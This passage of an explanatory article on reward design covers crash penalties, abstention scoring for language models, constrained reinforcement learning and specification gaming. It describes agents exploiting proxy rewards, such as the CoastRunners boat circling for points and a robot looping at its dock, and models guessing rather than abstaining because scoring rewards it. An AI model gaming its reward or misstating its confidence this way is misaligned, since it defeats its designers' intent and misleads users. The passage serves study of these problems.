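This gives 0.11 km for Isele and colleagues' reward function and 1.02 km for LeTS-Drive's. For human drivers, they used police-reported collisions among US drivers aged 16 and 17, who have more of them per kilometre than any other age group. They multiplied that rate by 37 to estimate the rate for a drunk driver of the same age. The United States allows teenagers to drive but forbids drunk driving, so the two rates are very rough bounds on the risk its society accepts.

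None of the nine reward functions requires a car to be safer than the estimate for the drunk teenager before driving scores as well as staying parked. Even under LeTS-Drive's reward function, a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as that estimate would score the same whether it drove or stayed parked.

The comparison is loose because police reports miss many minor bumps, and because LeTS-Drive's car moves through crowds at walking pace, so a kilometre there is not much like a kilometre of ordinary road. But these differences seem unlikely to explain a factor of 2,000, and one crash in 26 short trips would be unacceptable even without the comparison. To match the drunk teenager's rate of roughly one collision per 2,000 km, Isele and colleagues would have needed a collision penalty of about 180,000 instead of 10.

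### The car that learns to stay parked

A designer might have a good reason to keep the penalty low. With a heavy penalty, a car that drives badly at the start of training may learn to stay parked, just as the delivery robot may learn to stand still. Knox and colleagues accept that a learning algorithm could get stuck in this way, even though its current policy would indeed be too dangerous.

They reply that designers can avoid the trap without misstating how bad a crash is. Designers can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the car improves. By the ratio formula, a car that crashes on half of its trips will keep driving only if the penalty is below the success reward. Once it crashes on one trip in 10, the penalty can rise to almost 9 times the success reward, and at one in 100, to almost 99 times. The low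 penalty is temporary, so the final reward function still expresses the risk that people would accept.

A permanently low penalty has no such correction. It keeps a beginner driving, but it gives a skilled driver no reason to avoid a risk of one in 20. I think Knox and colleagues are right about which policy the final reward values make optimal. Only experiments can settle whether a learning algorithm would keep adapting as the penalty rises or would park at some stage.

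### Right, wrong and "I don't know"

A language model that answers factual questions faces a similar choice. Its safe default is to abstain, for instance by replying "I don't know", and its version of a crash is a wrong answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, where t is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. If an answer is right with probability p, giving it earns on average

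p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t, so answering is worthwhile only above the threshold. The penalty is again the ratio (1 − q)/q, where q = 1 − t is the tolerated error probability. A threshold of 0.5 needs a penalty of 1, a threshold of 0.75 a penalty of 3 (the paper misprints it as 2), and a threshold of 0.9 a penalty of 9.

If wrong answers carry no penalty, the threshold is 0 and guessing is always better than abstaining, because even a one-in-a-thousand chance of a point is better than none. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks for language models and found that nine mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. They argue that this is one reason models still *hallucinate*, or confidently produce plausible falsehoods, since developers choose between models by their scores on such tests, and a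 model that guesses scores higher than an otherwise identical one that admits uncertainty.

A follow-up paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), reports that OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. But o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors.

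Researchers express the same incentive in different units. Here are three equivalent scoring rules for a threshold of 0.75:

| Scoring rule | Right | Abstain | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for errors | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| Smaller units | 0.25 | 0 | −0.75 |
| Credit for abstaining | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |

Dividing the first row by 4 gives the second, and adding 0.75 to every score in the second gives the third. Adding a constant doesn't change the best choice here because the model gives exactly one reply to each question. The third version may be the easiest to explain. If abstaining earns 75% of the credit, guessing is worthwhile only when you are more than 75% sure.

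A designer who picks +1, 0 and −1 because they look neutral has also picked a threshold. As Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, point out, these rewards tell a model to answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. That may suit a quiz but not a question about drug doses. (The normalisation in GRPO complicates this.)

### Telling a model the threshold

Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the scoring rule in each question, so that a single model can guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. This works only if the model can judge how likely it is to be right and acts on that judgement.

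In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all of which newer models have since overtaken. The four models abstained more often as the threshold rose. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, however, all of them scored below 0 on the penalty scale, which means their accuracy on the questions they answered was below the threshold. They would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

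Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 leading models that wrong answers to mathematics, medical and science questions would carry a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100, and the models responded even less. With a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. Yet whatever the penalty, the models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. Models may respond more on SimpleQA because it asks for obscure facts, which they may more easily recognise as unfamiliar.

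Language models may have useful information about their own reliability that they don't use when deciding whether to answer. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models keep answering under high penalties even when their stated confidence implies that they should abstain. Applying the optimal threshold to that stated confidence afterwards gave significantly better scores.

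A model can abstain more often without following the threshold. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of four small open models. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that told the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but it lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it. Testing only one threshold, with the extra line, could therefore have made the models look very careful.

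Moon also gave the models a candidate answer and the probability that it was correct, so they only had to compare two numbers. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, they averaged 0.037. Two somewhat larger models did better on this test, scoring 0.46 and 0.31, but still barely adjusted to the threshold when deciding about their own answers. These models are much smaller than the four in the SimpleQA experiment, so the results do not show how the best current models would behave.

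### Training with a penalty for wrong answers

Mohamadi and colleagues had more success by putting the penalty into the training reward. They trained a small model on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, with +1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. Under these rewards, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 0, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With λ at 1, 2 or 5, it got fewer than 2% wrong and abstained on 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones.

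They found a similar but weaker pattern when they trained a larger model on competition mathematics. Raising λ from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% of all problems, but the model abstained on 34%, and its right answers fell from about 89% to 63%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how heavily errors are penalised. If each wrong answer cancels one right answer, the model trained with λ = 0 scores higher, at 0.77 points per problem against 0.60, but if each cancels ten, the model trained with λ = 10 does, at 0.35 against −0.25.

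In the logic puzzles, training with a penalty of λ = 20 produced a model that always abstained, which earns 0 points. Training had failed to find a much better policy. When Mohamadi and colleagues scored their other models with the same penalty, the one trained with λ = 10 earned 0.559 points per puzzle.

The model trained with λ = 10 also nearly got stuck abstaining. About 80 steps into training, it abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles, but by step 300 that had dropped to 10%. Training a model with λ = 10 until it recovers, then raising λ to 20, would directly test the gradual increase that Knox and colleagues recommend for cars.

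A reward can set the right threshold without giving the model an accurate estimate of its chances of being right. Suppose a model believes it is 80% likely to be right on some group of questions but is right on only 60% of them. With a threshold of 0.75, it will answer and lose 0.6 points per question on average. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared two remedies for a 14-billion-parameter model. The researchers trained the model itself with rewards of 1 − t, 0 and −t, in four variants, and found no consistent gains from the changes they tested. They also trained a separate component to predict whether the unchanged model's answers were right, and released an answer only if the predicted probability exceeded the threshold.

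On the TriviaQA question set, this component released answers to 30.9% of the questions, compared with 20.2% for a simpler filter based on the model's own assessment of its answers. The error rate among the released answers fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. On a second set of questions, which it had not been trained on, the component beat the simpler filter but still scored worse than always abstaining. Moon found that a filter of this kind could also score worse than always abstaining when its probabilities came from one set of questions and it was tested on another.

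Another approach is to reward the model for reporting its confidence accurately and leave the threshold to whoever uses the answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence c with each answer, and subtract (1 − c)² from its reward if the answer is right and c² if it is wrong. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected deduction is

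p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²

which is smallest when c = p, so the model does best by reporting its true chance of being right. The deduction is then p(1 − p), and subtracting it from the expected point for a right answer leaves p². Guessing therefore still pays, but only a guess with an honestly low confidence earns the full p². Mohamadi and colleagues trained a model in a similar way and applied thresholds to its stated confidence. It did as well as their own models when errors were free, and worse when errors carried a penalty.

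## How large must a penalty be to rule an outcome out?

No finite penalty makes an agent refuse every conceivable gamble, but one can be large enough to make a robot refuse every gamble it faces in a particular building. If the delivery robot's only risky option is the short route, which has a 5% chance of a crash, then that route is worth 75.6 − 0.05P, where P is the crash penalty. The long route is worth 65, so the robot will never choose the short route if the penalty is above 212.

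Designers rarely know the risks this precisely, so several researchers have looked for penalties that are guaranteed to be large enough given a few facts about the task, such as the range of its rewards and how soon failure follows a mistake.

### Failure that is certain but delayed

When a car is going too fast to stop for a pedestrian, it has not hit anybody yet, but no action can prevent the collision. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) call such a state irrecoverable in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*. The designer lists only the unsafe states, such as collisions. The analysis assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result, and that every irrecoverable state leads to an unsafe one within H steps. For the car, H is at most the number of steps it takes to brake to a halt. Once the agent enters an unsafe state, it stays there forever and receives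 the penalty P at every step.

To find a sufficient P, take the worst case. The unsafe action earns the highest possible reward, r_max, on each of the H steps before failure, and the safe action earns the lowest, r_min, forever. The unsafe action is then worth

r_max(1 + γ + … + γᴴ⁻¹) − P(γᴴ + γᴴ⁺¹ + …) = (r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Pγᴴ)/(1 − γ)

and the safe action is worth r_min/(1 − γ). The safe action is better when

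P > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

Losing P forever is worth the same as a single penalty of P/(1 − γ) on entering the unsafe state. Here are both versions for a task whose rewards lie between 0 and 1:

| Discount factor | Steps to failure (H) | Penalty per step | Equivalent single penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10 | 0.106 | 10.6 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1.73 | 173 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.87 | 18.7 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 37,648 | about 376,000 |

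A later failure needs a larger penalty to rule it out, because the agent multiplies a penalty H steps away by γᴴ. With γ = 0.9, if a mistake leads to a failure 100 steps later, the penalty counts for less than 0.003% of its size at the time of the mistake.

Because the last term of the bound is −r_max, high ordinary rewards can reduce the penalty needed. If ordinary rewards lie between 9 and 10, with γ = 0.99 and H = 10, the agent will avoid the unsafe state even if that state gives a reward of 8.8 per step. Standard versions of many simulated walking tasks include a constant bonus for staying upright, which has this effect. Thomas and colleagues removed the bonus from their tasks so that the task reward would not already encode safety.

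*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion for a single penalty on failure. If the dynamics are deterministic and there is an upper limit on the time to failure, some finite penalty, and any larger one, makes every optimal policy both safe and the best of the safe policies. The paper also shows how much the required penalty depends on the other rewards. In one example, with γ = 0.6, a satellite with a weak thruster has to hold its orbit without hitting the planet or drifting out of radio range. If it gets a reward of 1 at the target and 0 everywhere else, any positive penalty is enough. If it gets 1 for being at roughly the right distance, whatever its speed, the penalty has to be 111, because the satellite also gets this reward when it is moving too fast to avoid failure. A reward function that discourages high speeds instead needs a penalty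 of at least 136.

A designer can sometimes shorten the delay before the penalty instead of making the penalty larger. Massiani and colleagues describe a robot that can drive off a shelf and break when it hits the floor. When one failure leads to another, they recommend penalising the first, which here means crossing the edge rather than hitting the floor.

Thomas and colleagues turned their bound into an algorithm. The agent learns to predict the results of its actions, imagines the next 10 steps, and recalculates P from the lowest and highest rewards it has seen. On four simulated robots, its return matched or exceeded that of several other safe-learning methods, with a fraction of their safety violations. Some violations remained. The theorem does not rule these out, because its proof requires cautious predictions that always include the true outcome. The practical version averages its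 predictions instead of using the worst one, because the worst-case version explored too little.

### Failure that is only likely

The argument is harder to make when actions have random results. In an appendix, Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension in which an action counts as safe if the agent can keep its chance of eventual failure below p, and any other action leads to failure within H steps with probability at least q. One of the resulting conditions on the penalty divides by qγᴴ − p. But they also note that q cannot exceed p, which makes this divisor negative, and with rewards between 0 and 1 no positive penalty then satisfies the inequality from which the condition is derived. This failure makes sense, because if one action has a failure probability just below p and another just above it, only an enormous penalty can turn that small difference into a large difference in value.

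*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2024) includes this difference in its calculation. It defines the *Minmax penalty* as the smallest penalty that makes optimal policies safe for any task rewards within a known range. A safe policy here minimises the probability of ending in an unsafe state, though that probability may still be above zero.

Their formula uses two properties of the environment. The *diameter* D is the longest time, on average, that a policy can take to end the episode. The *controllability* C describes how much the agent's choices affect its safety. In the proof, it acts as the smallest non-zero difference between two policies' probabilities of failure. The reward for entering an unsafe state should then be below

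min{R_min, (R_min − R_max)D/C}

where R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest task rewards.

Suppose one policy's probability of failure is at least C higher than another's. If R_min ≤ 0 ≤ R_max, the task rewards in an episode add up to between R_min × D and R_max × D on average. The riskier policy's average task reward can therefore exceed the safer policy's by at most (R_max − R_min)D, while its average penalty is larger by at least C times the penalty's size. A penalty above (R_max − R_min)D/C outweighs any possible gain from the task.

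The formula can fail when the condition on the signs isn't met. If every step earns −1, R_min and R_max are equal and the formula gives a threshold of −1. A lava pit with a reward of −2 falls below that threshold, but an agent beside the pit and ten steps from its goal would still earn more by jumping in (−2) than by walking to the goal (−10).

The guarantee also covers many reward functions that the designer will never use. Suppose the delivery robot can only take one of its two routes or stand still. Its rewards other than the crash penalty range from −1 to 99 (the arrival reward minus the last step's penalty), its longest episode lasts 50 steps, and the smallest difference in crash risk is 0.05. The formula gives a penalty of 100 × 50/0.05 = 100,000, although 212 would be enough. The larger penalty would be enough even if the reward function gave 99 on every step of a risky policy.

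The original version of the paper presented the formula as an exact threshold, below which the optimal policy would be unsafe for all task rewards. This cannot be right, because an agent that earns 1 at a safe goal and 0 everywhere else has no reason to enter an unsafe state, even without a penalty. The 2024 version replaces the threshold with a lower and an upper bound. It also proves that estimating the Minmax penalty accurately is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case.

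Their practical algorithm avoids calculating C and D. In the latest version, described in *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026), the agent tracks the lowest and highest state values it has estimated and uses the difference between them as the penalty. The designer still has to specify which transitions are unsafe, but the rule adds no constants to tune.

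The penalty can adapt to risk because it feeds back into the values. Suppose that in the worst state the agent fails with probability q whatever it does. If a is the highest value and b is the worst state's value before the penalty, the difference is a − (b − qP), so the penalty settles at

P = (a − b)/(1 − q)

With q = 0.5, this is twice the original gap, and it rises as failure becomes harder to avoid. If some state always leads to failure, an undiscounted penalty would keep growing. The rule is therefore a heuristic and lacks the theorem's guarantee.

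In a gridworld with lava next to the starting point, the researchers varied the probability that the agent slips from 0 to 0.5. When the agent never slipped, a fairly small learned penalty kept it out of the lava. As slips became more likely, the learned penalty grew and the agent took longer, safer paths, but its failure rate still rose because it started so close to the lava.

They also tested the method in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, on one where the robot has to reach a goal without touching hazards. The learned penalty reduced failures far more than two established methods that limit the expected cost of failures. Those methods earned higher returns but often ended their episodes early in collisions. The researchers had set the permitted cost to 0, while earlier work usually allows more, such as 25. That is a fair test of ruling failure out, but the results are little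 help in judging which method is better when some failures are acceptable.

### What an oversized penalty costs

If the optimal policy can avoid failure completely, theory puts no upper limit on the penalty. Learning is another matter. Nangue Tasse and colleagues illustrate this with a chain of four states, for which they compared the optimal policies under a range of penalties. Penalties that were too small allowed unsafe behaviour, while those that were too large made learning take longer. Thomas and colleagues saw the same trade-off when they fixed the penalty by hand in their robot experiments: larger values led to substantially fewer violations, but the agent's rewards rose more slowly. (Very large rewards can also destabilise the training of a neural network.)

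When no useful policy is free of risk, an oversized penalty also changes which policy is best. Suppose the delivery robot's long route has a crash risk of 1 in 1,000, and only standing still is free of risk. With a penalty above about 115,000, the robot's best policy is to stand still. The Minmax formula now gives a penalty of 5,000,000, because C has fallen to 0.001. This penalty minimises the probability of a crash, as the formula is designed to do, but the robot delivers nothing. A designer who wants any deliveries has to decide how much crash risk to accept.

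### Setting a limit instead of a price

The designer could state that decision directly. In a *constrained* problem, the agent maximises its expected return subject to a limit on some expected cost:

maximise E[G] subject to E[cost] ≤ d

In the delivery robot example, a crash has a cost of 1, everything else has a cost of 0, and the limit d is 0.01, or one crash per 100 deliveries. The return no longer includes the crash penalty, so the short route is worth 75.6 and the long one 65. The best policy within the limit takes the short route on one delivery in five, which gives a crash rate of 1% and an average return of 67.1.

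No fixed penalty reliably produces this policy. If the penalty is below 212, the robot should always take the short route, and if it is above 212, always the long one. At 212, every mixture of the two is equally good, including mixtures that break the limit. Massiani and colleagues make the same point with a two-action example and conclude that penalties alone are ill-suited to tasks that allow a non-zero risk.

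A common approach is to let an algorithm adjust the penalty during training. The adjustable penalty is called a *Lagrange multiplier*, written λ. The agent maximises E[G] − λ(E[cost] − d), and after each round of training the algorithm compares the observed cost c with the limit:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(c − d))

The penalty rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while the agent is within it. The constant η sets the size of these adjustments.

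Suppose λ starts at 0, η is 100, and the robot switches to the best route as soon as λ changes. At first it takes the short route and crashes on 5% of deliveries, so λ rises by 4 per round. After about 53 rounds, λ passes 212 and the robot switches to the long route. Its crash rate drops to 0, so λ falls by 1 per round until the short route is attractive again. From then on, the robot spends about one round in five on the short route. Its average crash rate is the permitted 1%, but the rate in any one round is either 5% or 0, so an engineer who keeps the final policy gets one of those two rates.

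Real agents change more gradually, but they also oscillate. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) traced the oscillation to an update that responds only to accumulated violations. It added terms for the current violation and for how fast it is changing, as many industrial controllers do, and reported better results on Safety Gym. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between this method and a plain multiplier on its own tasks, even after considerable tuning. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) replaces the controller with one that estimates and compensates for disturbances, and *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) smooths the multiplier's response. Without smoothing, the best multiplier for a fixed policy jumps from zero to its maximum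 as the cost crosses the limit, even if the algorithm knows the cost exactly.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that constraints should nevertheless be the default for non-negotiable requirements, because a bad η leads to a poor solution of the right problem, whereas a bad penalty changes the problem being solved. They trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%, and tried the same 20 values, spread over six orders of magnitude, first as fixed penalties and then as η. No penalty brought the average within one percentage point of 70%, while 15 of the 20 values of η did. The constrained classifier was 84% accurate, compared with 74% for the penalty that came closest to 70% while still meeting the requirement.

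Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable penalty, and the task did not involve reinforcement learning. Their argument about accountability doesn't depend on the experiment. Raising a crash limit from 1% to 2% visibly relaxes a requirement, but lowering a crash penalty from 212 to 150 looks like routine tuning.

*Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) compared a fixed penalty with a multiplier method in reinforcement learning, and the fixed penalty did better. The agent had to explore a small gridworld as evenly as possible within a safety limit. Fixed penalties spanning several orders of magnitude worked, while the best version of the multiplier method kept oscillating around the limit. In this task, however, the agent could meet the limit and still explore almost as evenly. When safety and reward hardly conflict,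 an oversized penalty does little harm, as with the satellite that earned its reward only at the target. The delivery robot's designer can't rely on this, because the fast route is also the dangerous one.

A limit on expected cost also permits individual episodes with very high costs. On a Safety Gym driving task, *Saute RL* reports that Stooke and colleagues' method had an average cost of 13.7 per episode, but 1 episode in 100 had a cost of at least 83. Training without any safety measure gave a higher average, 19.9, but 1 episode in 100 had a cost of at least 68. The paper's own method includes the remaining safety budget in the agent's state, so that the limit applies to each episode. Its average cost was 0.22, and at least 99% of episodes had zero cost, though its task score was slightly lower.

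The designer of a constraint still chooses what counts as a cost, how much of it to allow and over what period. If a scraped wall and an injured person both cost 1, the agent will treat them as equally bad. Once the agent's cost is well below the limit, λ falls towards zero and the agent has no reason to avoid further crashes until its cost reaches the limit again.

The algorithm also needs its own constants. According to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), a multiplier that is too small lets the agent violate the constraint while it learns, and one that starts too large can slow learning. A popular variant, the augmented Lagrangian, adds a second penalty that grows with the square of the violation. *CSPO* (2026) notes that the strength of this penalty often needs careful tuning for each task.

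*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how such a choice can bring back the old trade-off. The researchers tested eight fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 in each environment. They set the upper bound at the largest value up to which the agent kept more than 75% of the return it earned without a penalty. This bound prevents excessive caution, but it also stops the algorithm from applying a larger multiplier when one is needed to enforce the limit.

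*FAITH* (2026) points out that fixed penalties and multipliers both make safety compete with reward inside the agent's objective. The alternative is to block unsafe actions before the agent carries them out. *Learning When to Act* (2026) compared this kind of override with a multiplier for simulated controllers that also choose how long to wait between updates. On a quadrotor, the best saved version of the multiplier agent violated the safety condition up to 35% of the time, and the final version 59%. On a pendulum, the final multiplier agents averaged 43%, with a standard deviation of 49 points, so some training runs must have produced fairly safe controllers and others very unsafe ones. The override had no violations, by construction. With an override, the designer doesn't need to choose a penalty for failure, but has to supply a check that detects danger while a safe action is still available.

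## When does a badly chosen constant lead to specification gaming?

Penalties, limits and overrides all deal with outcomes that the designer wants to prevent. A reward for something harmless can also be too large. Suppose the delivery robot earns 30 for reaching a destination 50 steps away, and the episode ends when it arrives. To encourage it to keep its battery full, the designer adds a bonus of 1 for touching the charging dock next to its starting point. The robot can collect this bonus every 5 steps by leaving the dock and coming straight back, and there is no time limit.

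A bonus of 1 looks negligible beside a goal of 30. But with γ = 0.99, going back to the dock forever is worth

γ⁵ + γ¹⁰ + γ¹⁵ + … = γ⁵/(1 − γ⁵) ≈ 19.4

and the goal is worth only 30γ⁵⁰, or about 18.2. Visiting the dock for a while and then leaving for the goal is worth something in between. The optimal policy is therefore never to deliver the parcel.

To restore the intended order, the goal reward R has to satisfy Rγ⁵⁰ > γ⁵/(1 − γ⁵), which means

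R > 1/(γ⁴⁵(1 − γ⁵))

At γ = 0.99 this comes to about 32, so the designer was only slightly off. The table shows the same calculation for other discount factors.

| Discount factor | Dock visits forever | Goal of 30 | Goal reward needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 280 |
| 0.95 | 3.4 | 2.3 | 44 |
| 0.98 | 9.4 | 10.9 | 26 |
| 0.99 | 19.4 | 18.2 | 32 |
| 0.999 | 199.4 | 28.5 | 210 |

When the discount factor γ is low, a reward for reaching a goal 50 steps away is worth very little. When γ is close to 1, the goal reward keeps most of its value, but bonuses far in the future also add more to the total. A goal reward of 30 is large enough to outweigh the bonuses only if γ is between about 0.966 and 0.988, and a goal reward of 25 is too small at any γ.

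An engineer might raise the discount factor γ from 0.99 to 0.999 because the robot seems short-sighted. With a goal reward of 35, the robot delivered its parcels before the change, but its best policy is now to stay by the dock, even though the reward function is the same.

Cutting the bonus to 0.93 would also restore the order at γ = 0.99, but it has the same weakness. Giving the bonus only once per episode is much safer, because a single bonus can never be worth more than 1. A time limit helps less than one might expect, because without discounting the robot would keep visiting the dock until it had just 50 steps left, and only then deliver.

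### The boat and the bicycle

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes an agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The researchers used the game's score as the reward, assuming it would reflect the aim of finishing the race. However, the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20% more on average than human players.

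The boat's reward function had a different fault from the robot's, although the behaviour looks similar. The robot's reward for arriving at its dock was too small, whereas the boat had no reward for finishing that could be enlarged. Multiplying the points for every target by ten would leave the lagoon ahead by the same proportion. The score was the wrong measure of what the researchers wanted. They could have added a reward for finishing, and its size would then have mattered. Letting each target count only once per race would also have removed the reason to circle.

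The simulated bicycle that circled its starting point, at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, is closer to a case of wrong magnitude. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rewarded progress towards the goal, a sensible measure, but set the penalty for riding away at zero.

Suppose the reward is proportional to the distance gained. On a circle with a radius of 30 metres, the bicycle gets about 60 metres closer to a distant goal during one half of each lap and loses that distance again during the other half. Ten laps then earn as much for progress as riding straight to a goal 600 metres away, and the bicycle can ride an eleventh. If losing a metre cost as much as gaining one earned, a full lap would earn nothing. (Circles of this size are also very stable for a bicycle, which probably made them easy to discover.)

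The distinction between a wrong magnitude and a wrong measure is partly one of notation, because a missing term is the same as a term with a weight of zero. In practice, the distinction determines whether the designer can fix the behaviour by changing numbers or has to measure something new. Randløv and Alstrøm already measured whether the bicycle was getting closer to the goal, so they could penalise moving away from it. OpenAI needed a signal for finishing the race, which the game's score did not provide.

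### Means treated as ends

Charging a battery, hitting targets and heading towards a goal are useful because of what they lead to. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) calls such steps *instrumental goals*, and calls the things people want for their own sake *terminal goals*. It shows that even a slight reward for an instrumental goal can ruin an agent's behaviour.

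Marklund and colleagues use an example with three states and compare policies by their average reward per step, without discounting. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. Each time it tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability ε and reaches the instrumental goal, which has a reward of −1. It can stay there for any number of steps or move straight to the terminal goal, which has a large reward M. After the terminal goal, it returns to the common state.

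If M = 100 and ε = 0.01, a full round lasts 102 steps on average and earns 99, or 0.97 per step. If the proxy reward at the instrumental goal is M/20 = 5 instead of −1, a full round earns 105 under the proxy, or 1.03 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal earns 5 per step. The agent therefore maximises the proxy by staying there, but its true reward is then −1 on every step, the worst average any policy can have.

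With these numbers, any proxy reward above 0.99, just under 1% of the terminal reward M, is enough to cause this, so 5 is more than enough. Raising M doesn't help if the designer keeps the proxy reward at a twentieth of M, because staying is then the better policy whenever a round takes more than 21 steps.

Marklund and colleagues give a formal definition of this error. A proxy *conflates* reward and value if, up to a positive affine transformation, it equals

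(1 − β)r + βV

where r is the true reward, V is the value of each state under the best policy (measured relative to the average reward), and β is the degree of conflation. The instrumental goal has a low reward but a very high value, because the terminal goal is one step away. With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, a β of just over 2% is enough to keep the agent at the instrumental goal. They prove that for any fixed degree of conflation, however small, the agent will end up there if M is large enough and ε small enough.

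Their theorem covers only this three-state example, but they expect the same problem wherever high-reward states are hard to revisit and some states with high value but below-average reward are easy to revisit. The delivery robot meets both conditions, since it can arrive only once but can return to its dock indefinitely.

This is consistent with the result that potential-based shaping is harmless, even when the designer uses each state's value as the potential. Shaping rewards the agent for a change in value, whereas a proxy that conflates reward and value rewards it for every step it spends in a valuable state.

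A bad constant can also be learned rather than set by hand. Researchers often learn a reward function from people's choices between short clips of behaviour, assuming that people compare only the rewards within each clip. If people also consider how well each clip sets the agent up for the future, the algorithm can learn value instead of reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data on such choices between single steps, it learns the value function plus a constant. They see a similar effect in an earlier experiment by Ibarz and colleagues with the game Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent trained on a learned reward function stayed indefinitely on the top rung of a ladder it had to use on its way to a key.

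### Why nearly every proxy can mislead

In all these examples, the proxy gives a higher return to the worse of two policies. Skalse and colleagues turned this into a definition. Let J₁ and J₂ be the expected returns under two reward functions. The functions are *hackable*, for a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

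If no such pair exists, they are *unhackable*. Ties are allowed, so an unhackable proxy may omit some differences that matter to the designer, as long as it never reverses one.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The proxy gives 1 for each clean room. If the true rewards are 1, 1.5 and 2, the proxy is unhackable, because any two rooms together are worth more than any single room. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy is hackable, because it gives 2 for cleaning the attic and bedroom and 1 for cleaning only the kitchen, while the true rewards are 2.5 and 3. The proxy becomes hackable once the kitchen's true reward passes 2.5.

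So far, the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Suppose it can also choose at random. Under the proxy, always cleaning the attic earns 1, and cleaning the kitchen nine times in ten earns 0.9 on average. Under the first set of true rewards, the same two policies earn 1 and 1.8. The proxy ranks them in the wrong order, so it is no longer unhackable once the robot can randomise.

Unhackability is so demanding because return is a weighted sum. The *visit count* F(s, a) of a policy is the expected number of times that it takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. The policy's expected return is

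J = Σ R(s, a)F(s, a)

with one term for each state and action. The rewards are the weights, and the return is linear in the visit counts.

Suppose the delivery robot's rewards depend only on arrivals and crashes. An arrival is worth 100 under both reward functions, but a crash is worth −100 under the proxy and −1,000 under the true reward. A new policy brings two more arrivals and one more crash per hundred attempts. The average return per attempt then changes by 2 − 1 = 1 under the proxy and by 2 − 10 = −8 under the true reward.

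A smaller error narrows the range of trade-offs that cause such a reversal, but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose an arrival earns 100 and the crash penalty is set to 100 when it should be 101. A policy change that adds 1,005 arrivals and 1,000 crashes per 100,000 attempts then raises the proxy return by 0.005 per attempt and lowers the true return by the same amount. Whenever two reward functions penalise crashes differently relative to arrivals, some trade of more crashes for more arrivals raises the return under one and lowers it under the other.

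The general proof uses the same idea. Think of each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. Each reward function picks out a direction in which returns rise fastest. Unless the two functions agree on which way is up, a small step can go uphill for one and downhill for the other. If the agent can vary its action probabilities freely around some policy, even by tiny amounts, it can take a step in any direction that the environment allows. Skalse and colleagues conclude that, on any set of policies with this freedom, two unhackable reward functions must either rank all the policies identically, or one of them must give every policy the same return. (Their abstract mentions only the second possibility.)

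The theorem still applies even if we consider only the set of all policies whose proxy return is within a given distance of the best, or only the set of policies that nearly always take the same action in each state.

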